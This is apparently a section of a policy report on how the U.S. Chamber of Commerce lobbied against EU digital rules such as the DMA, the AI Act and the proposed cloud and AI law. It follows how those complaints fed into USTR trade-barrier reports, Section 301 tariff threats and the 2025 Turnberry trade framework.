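The Commission has continued to enforce the law despite American objections. On 8 July 2026 the General Court dismissed Apple's challenge to its designation as a gatekeeper for the App Store and iOS (Xinhua, *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The ruling depended on questions such as whether Apple's app stores count as one service. Apple could still appeal on points of law.

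Two weeks later, the Commission announced the Google fines in *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). It said Google had favoured its own services in search results and restricted app developers from directing customers to offers outside Google Play. The Commission gave Google 60 days to comply, called the fines proportionate and acknowledged that Google had made substantial progress on search. It was still discussing how the ruling should apply to Google's AI-generated search answers.

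The search decision lends some support to the Chamber's complaint that the DMA is vague. The law bans self-preferencing in two sentences, but according to Rijo, the Commission needed 153 pages to apply the ban. Under the Commission's test, Google breaches the ban if it offers a service separate from its search engine, other companies offer similar services, and Google treats its own more favourably. Nine Google services met the test, including the games that appear when someone searches for solitaire.

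The Commission imposed the fine later than it had reportedly planned. The German newspaper Handelsblatt, citing unnamed Commission sources, reported that officials had put off a penalty due within days, according to osna.fm's *EU Postpones Major Fines Against Google Under Digital Markets Act Rules*. heise online's *Halt of Google fine* described reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had intervened. More than 30 campaign groups then sent her a letter, quoted in Open Markets Institute's *Over 30 Civil Society Orgs Express ‘Grave Concern’*, that linked the "apparent retreat" to pressure from the Trump administration, which had threatened tariffs over EU digital rules.

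The Commission gave a different reason. On 8 May it said Google was getting a little more time because its previous proposal had fallen short, according to Emirates 24/7's *Google has bit more time to address concerns in EU investigation* (2026), a Reuters report. The changes Google was testing by July are consistent with this. The account of von der Leyen's intervention rests on unnamed sources, and the campaigners inferred the American role largely from the timing. Both explanations could be true, but the postponement accounts for only part of the delay. Under the DMA, the Commission should try to finish such cases within 12 months. It opened this one in March 2024, so the case was already a year late by March 2026, when the campaigners say the fine was due.

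The Chamber now also complains about how the Commission conducts competition investigations. Its October 2026 paper, *The European Commission's Attack on In-House Counsel Privilege*, objects to an order that the US chipmaker Broadcom hand over documents held in the United States. American law keeps a company's communications with its own staff lawyers confidential, but EU competition law does not.

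## How did the Chamber turn EU digital rules into a trade dispute?

The Chamber has lobbied the EU over its digital rules and has also asked the US government to treat them as a trade problem, describing them as non-tariff barriers (rules or practices, other than customs duties, that hinder trade). The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) handles such barriers. It negotiates trade agreements and investigates foreign trade practices.

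Every spring the USTR publishes a report on foreign trade barriers, the National Trade Estimate. Section 181 of the Trade Act of 1974 requires the USTR to identify "significant barriers" to American exports and electronic commerce, according to SIIA (2024), a software industry association. Businesses write in to describe the laws they object to, often with an estimate of the harm and a proposed remedy. Listing a law in the report has no legal effect on the foreign country, but it gives US negotiators an official grievance to raise in talks.

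The USTR can go further and open a case under Section 301 of the same Act, either on its own initiative or after a petition from a business. It must ask the foreign government for consultations, and then decide whether the practice burdens US commerce and is "unjustifiable", "unreasonable" or "discriminatory". If so, the US can impose import taxes and other sanctions, according to *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (Superville and Binkley, 2026). A practice can count as unreasonable without breaking a trade agreement, so the US does not have to win a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) first.

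### Complaints to the Biden administration

On 17 October 2023, three days before a US-EU summit, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) and 13 other associations asked President Biden to push back against European "regulatory overreach". In their letter, they complained about four digital measures: the AI Act, the DMA, the Data Act (which covers access to data from connected devices) and the EUCS, a planned cybersecurity certificate for cloud services. They also complained about rules on medicines, chemicals and corporate sustainability.

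The associations wrote that the AI Act was likely to apply different rules to American, European and Chinese models. The final Act does not do this, since its strictest duties depend on a model's capabilities, not its developer's nationality. Their point about the EUCS had more official support, as the USTR had already warned that the scheme could break the EU's WTO commitments.

But the Biden administration was moving away from the Chamber's view of digital trade. In the same month, the USTR withdrew its support for proposed WTO rules that would have protected cross-border data flows and shielded source code from forced disclosure. The Chamber and its allies were still objecting six months later, in their *Association Letter on Digital Trade* (2024) to the White House.

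A public row over the annual barriers report then began when John Murphy, the Chamber's head of international affairs, accused the USTR on X of scrubbing the forthcoming edition, according to ITIF's *Industry Slams NTE Digital Drawback* (2024). A USTR spokesperson replied that the report had become a way for "our biggest corporate stakeholders" to list any government action they disliked.

The USTR's National Trade Estimate report, published on 29 March 2024, left out the agency's earlier criticism of the DMA. INCOMPAS (2024), a trade association for internet and network companies, said the report had also left out references to the AI Act. Katherine Tai, then the US trade representative, defended the change by citing each government's "sovereign right to govern in the public interest", according to WTTL's *USTR National Trade Estimate Report Released* (2024). The Chamber responded the same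 day in *U.S. Chamber Decries USTR's Capitulation on Foreign Trade Barriers* (2024), saying the omissions risked "giving a green light" to foreign governments.

Murphy (2024) argued in April that WTO rules forbid discrimination in practice even where a law gives "formally identical" treatment to everyone, and that the DMA therefore belonged in the report. The WTO's agreement on services does contain such a rule, but it applies only to services that a member has agreed to open, and a complainant must show that the law shifts competition in favour of domestic suppliers. Murphy cited no ruling on the DMA and assumed that the law discriminates.

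The Chamber also signed NFTC's *Joint Association Memo on 2024 NTE Digital Trade Barrier Report* (2024), which argued that the USTR may record a foreign government's reasons for a measure but has no mandate to make a final judgment on them. This is hard to reconcile with the USTR report's definition of a barrier, quoted by SIIA, as a measure that "unduly" impedes trade, because officials can hardly decide what is undue without weighing the reasons for it. If the associations are right, a listing shows only that a law burdens American exporters, so it is poor evidence that the law is unfair.

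Lori Wallach, a trade campaigner at the American anti-monopoly group Economic Liberties, pointed out in the group's *USTR's 2024 Trade Barrier Report Makes U.S. Trade Policy More Consistent* (2024) that Congress or the administration was trying to pass some of the same kinds of policies at home. The USTR would have been criticising other countries for laws its own government wanted.

### The filings of March 2025

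The Chamber got a more sympathetic hearing when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. On 20 February the USTR asked for public comments on unfair foreign trade practices. Mondaq's *USTR Requests Public Comment on Unfair and Non-Reciprocal Foreign Trade Practices* (2025) links the request to two presidential memoranda, the second titled "Reciprocal Trade and Tariffs". According to the Federal Register notice (2025), the comments would help the USTR recommend "appropriate actions" to the president.

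The next day, Trump signed a memorandum on what he called the overseas extortion of American companies. In it he said he would consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations. The White House fact sheet named the DMA and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on illegal content and other online harms.

The Chamber then signed three documents over ten days in March. The first, *Coalition Letter Digital Trade USTR Greer* (2025), came from 36 associations and congratulated Jamieson Greer, the new trade representative. Without mentioning the EU, it sets out nine principles, including free movement of data, protection of source code, opposition to digital services taxes and an end to discriminatory rules on "cloud, AI, content, and competition".

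The second document, which Murphy signed, was the Chamber's own reply to the USTR's request. The reply was due on 11 March. Its Annex A lists trade barriers by country, and none of the eight EU entries is digital. They cover medicines, medical devices, money that national health systems claw back from manufacturers, supply-chain due diligence, deforestation, PFAS chemicals, methane and the carbon border charge. Most include a precise request. For instance, the Chamber wanted the EU to pause the carbon charge and to create a zero-risk category for countries such as the US under its deforestation rules.

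The U.S. Chamber of Commerce lists its digital complaints by subject in Annex B, with the EU alongside countries such as China, Canada and Türkiye. The table also includes measures by EU member states.

| Measure | Harm the Chamber described | Change it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| EUCS cloud certificate (planned) | Blocks US providers from key parts of the market unless they form joint ventures with European ones | None |
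| AI Act's draft code of practice | Restricts US models more than EU and Chinese ones; exposes trade secrets to authorities and competitors | Follow OECD and G7 definitions; do not class general-purpose AI as high-risk; focus on uses that could do significant, irreversible damage; protect privacy and intellectual property |
| DMA and DSA | Force companies to change business models, share data and open their products to rivals | None |
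| Section 19a of Germany's competition law | Restricts conduct beyond normal competition rules, and only for US companies | None |
| Fines under competition, data protection and digital laws | Fall on US companies while European competitors escape similar scrutiny | None |
| Digital services taxes in France, Italy and Spain | Target US companies and fragment the market | None, though it welcomed earlier US challenges |
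| Network fees (under consideration) | Make US content companies subsidise broadband; raise consumers' costs | None |
| 30% European content quota for streaming services | Adds costs and forces changes to business models | None |

The Chamber gave no monetary value for any of these measures, although in Annex A it estimated that restrictions on PFAS put $168 billion of US output at risk. In Annex B, it objected to the DMA but proposed specific changes only to the AI rules, and the final AI Act had already met its request on general-purpose AI.

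Some of the Chamber's claims are also inaccurate. It wrote that the DMA and the DSA both bind "gatekeepers", none of them European. This is true of the DMA, but the DSA has no gatekeepers, and the platforms under its strictest rules include the German retailer Zalando. The Chamber also said that EU competition fines had fallen "almost exclusively" on US firms, but its own report later that year put the American share of the fines at 55%.

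The third document, NFTC's *Multi association letter to President Trump on international AI priorities* (2025), followed on 12 March. In it, the Chamber and 13 other associations asked for a strong foreign-policy element in the administration's forthcoming AI Action Plan. They called the EU's AI rules "highly prescriptive and overarching" and warned that other countries might copy them. They wanted the government to write AI goals into future trade agreements and to use "available diplomatic and economic tools" to deter harmful regulation abroad.

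### The Chamber's position on tariffs

The Chamber opposed broad tariffs as a response to these complaints. It told the USTR that the annexes to its comments were "not intended to justify the application of broad-based tariffs". Citing New York Federal Reserve research on the 2018 tariffs, it argued that Americans pay most of the cost of US tariffs. It also said that more than half of US imports are materials and parts that American manufacturers need, and warned that other governments might retaliate against US services, whose exports had exceeded $1 trillion the year before. It preferred agreements in which both sides remove their barriers, and accepted tariffs only in narrower cases, mainly against foreign adversaries and state-run economies.

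The Chamber could consistently ask the US government to complain about EU digital rules while opposing tariffs on imports. The USTR had been listing trade barriers for decades, and most listings had not led to tariffs. A tariff imposed on behalf of technology companies would also raise costs for the Chamber's manufacturing and retail members.

But the Chamber could not keep the two aims separate in practice. Trump had tied tariffs to digital rules almost three weeks before the Chamber filed its comments. *Digital and tech industry urges Donald Trump to oppose European AI regulations*, Stieffatre's Agence Europe report on the joint AI letter, also mentioned the tariff threat, so it was public knowledge. The USTR had asked for evidence so that it could recommend remedies under a tariff policy, and the Chamber had no control over the remedy once it had supplied the evidence.

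The Chamber's wording also left room for tariffs. The joint AI letter did not specify which "economic tools" the government should use. In its comments, the Chamber praised the first Trump administration's "successful efforts" against digital services taxes. Those efforts were Section 301 cases in which the USTR threatened tariffs. The Chamber had therefore welcomed tariff threats, though it now hoped to avoid them on a larger scale.

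### What the Turnberry framework says

Trump and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen reached a trade deal in July 2025 at Turnberry, Trump's golf resort in Scotland, and the two sides published a joint statement on 21 August. The EU accepted a US tariff of 15% on most of its exports. Both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" and agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. The EU also confirmed that it would not adopt or maintain network usage fees.

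The promise on network fees settled one of the complaints in Annex B, although the EU had only been considering such fees. The statement does not name the DMA or the AI Act, but in it the EU promised to address American concerns about three of the non-digital measures in Annex A, which cover deforestation, the carbon border charge and due diligence.

The word "unjustified" let each side read the text its own way. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which had signed all the joint letters of 2023 and March 2025 with the Chamber, read it broadly. CCIA's *State of Play on Key Digital Trade Barriers* (2025) counted 67 digital trade barriers in the EU and its member states, and asked the US to seek a halt to new DMA investigations until the EU had reviewed the law. It also asked the USTR to warn European governments that suspended Section 301 cases would be revived unless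 they withdrew their digital services taxes. This was a more direct call for retaliation than anything in the Chamber's March filings.

The EU maintained that its digital laws were not up for negotiation. Four days after the joint statement, Trump threatened new tariffs on countries with digital taxes and regulations. Paula Pinho, the Commission's chief spokesperson, replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to regulate economic activity on its territory. Tai had used the same phrase in 2024 to explain why the USTR had dropped such laws from its report.

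### Section 301 threats and the Chamber's response

Trump threatened a Section 301 case in September 2025 after the Commission fined Google under competition law. In December the USTR warned that it might impose fees or restrictions on European service companies and named Spotify, SAP and Mistral among others.

Section 301 became more important in 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers. On 11 March, the USTR opened Section 301 investigations into industrial overcapacity in several economies, including the EU. AmCham EU's *Statement on Section 301 investigations* (2026) describes them as part of an attempt to rebuild the tariff system after the ruling. The investigations did not concern digital rules, but the European technology association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) worried that any resulting measures could undermine the Turnberry framework.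 Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reports that Trump also threatened a 100% tariff on goods from EU countries planning new digital services taxes.

The Chamber supported the framework throughout. In *U.S. Chamber Applauds European Parliament Turnberry Vote* (2026), Marjorie Chorlins welcomed Parliament's approval on 16 June and called for more work on regulatory concerns "on both sides of the Atlantic".

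On 21 July, 25 members of Congress urged Trump to act against EU technology rules (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*). They wanted a Section 301 investigation of the DMA and the DSA (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). On 22 July, the Chamber and BusinessEurope welcomed the U.S.-EU trade framework taking effect and asked both governments to "resist pressure to deploy tariffs as leverage" outside "legitimate trade remedy law" (*U.S. Chamber, BusinessEurope Welcome U.S.-EU Trade Pact*, 2026).

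On 23 July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA. Greer called the EU's recent actions a real threat to the stability of transatlantic trade, according to *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税* (冯, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The following day Trump announced a Section 301 investigation into EU fines on American technology companies. He predicted "a substantial TARIFF" and said the penalties would be "entirely reversed".

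The joint statement with BusinessEurope doesn't make clear whether the Chamber would oppose a tariff over the Google fine. Trade remedy law usually means duties against dumped or subsidised imports, and in that sense it would not cover such a tariff. But Section 301 is also an established part of US trade law. The two federations mentioned neither Section 301 nor the DMA. They wrote only of reducing regulatory barriers, and welcomed a new US-EU Technology Dialogue whose subjects include AI governance.

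Yan Guangpu, a trade specialist whom 冯 interviewed, said a Section 301 case would probably lead the US to retaliate against European exporters that have little to do with technology. American companies that buy from those exporters would share the cost, the outcome the Chamber had warned against in 2025. It is unclear whether the USTR has formally opened the investigation. In early November Malte Lohan of AmCham EU said that the Turnberry deal had brought predictability but that the relationship remained volatile.

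### The proposed cloud and AI law

While the Chamber was defending the framework, it was also campaigning against the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), which the Commission presented in June 2026 as part of a package to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology. The law would set "sovereignty" requirements for the cloud and AI services that public bodies buy. Von der Leyen said the aim was to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over critical European systems.

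Writing for the Chamber, Heiber, Torres and Bradley (2026) argued in *Europe's Tech Sovereignty Gamble* that the proposal confuses whether a government keeps control of its systems with where its supplier has its headquarters. They preferred risk-based rules that would apply equally to all suppliers. They also predicted that the proposal would raise prices and slow innovation, but gave no figures.

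The Chamber has a stronger complaint of discrimination against CADA than against the DMA, whose thresholds depend on size. If the Chamber describes CADA correctly, an American cloud provider could fail the law's test because of its nationality, however secure its service is. But this would affect only public contracts, mainly the more sensitive ones.

In July, *Sovereignty Shouldn't Mean Exclusion* (Heiber, 2026) added an argument from reciprocity, listing European companies that do sensitive work for the US government. Airbus is supplying the basic design for 42 military communications satellites, and Thales makes covers for electronic passports. Heiber's first example, Leonardo DRS, develops key components for the US Navy's ballistic missile submarines. Heiber calls it Italian, but it is a Virginia-based subsidiary of an Italian company, and agreements with the Pentagon limit its parent's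 control. Washington therefore does take ownership into account, but it manages the risk with conditions instead of a ban. The Chamber could reasonably ask the EU to offer American cloud companies similar terms.

Such terms would have to deal with the danger von der Leyen described, that a foreign government could order a company to cut off its service. Neither Chamber article explains how an American provider could refuse such an order from Washington.
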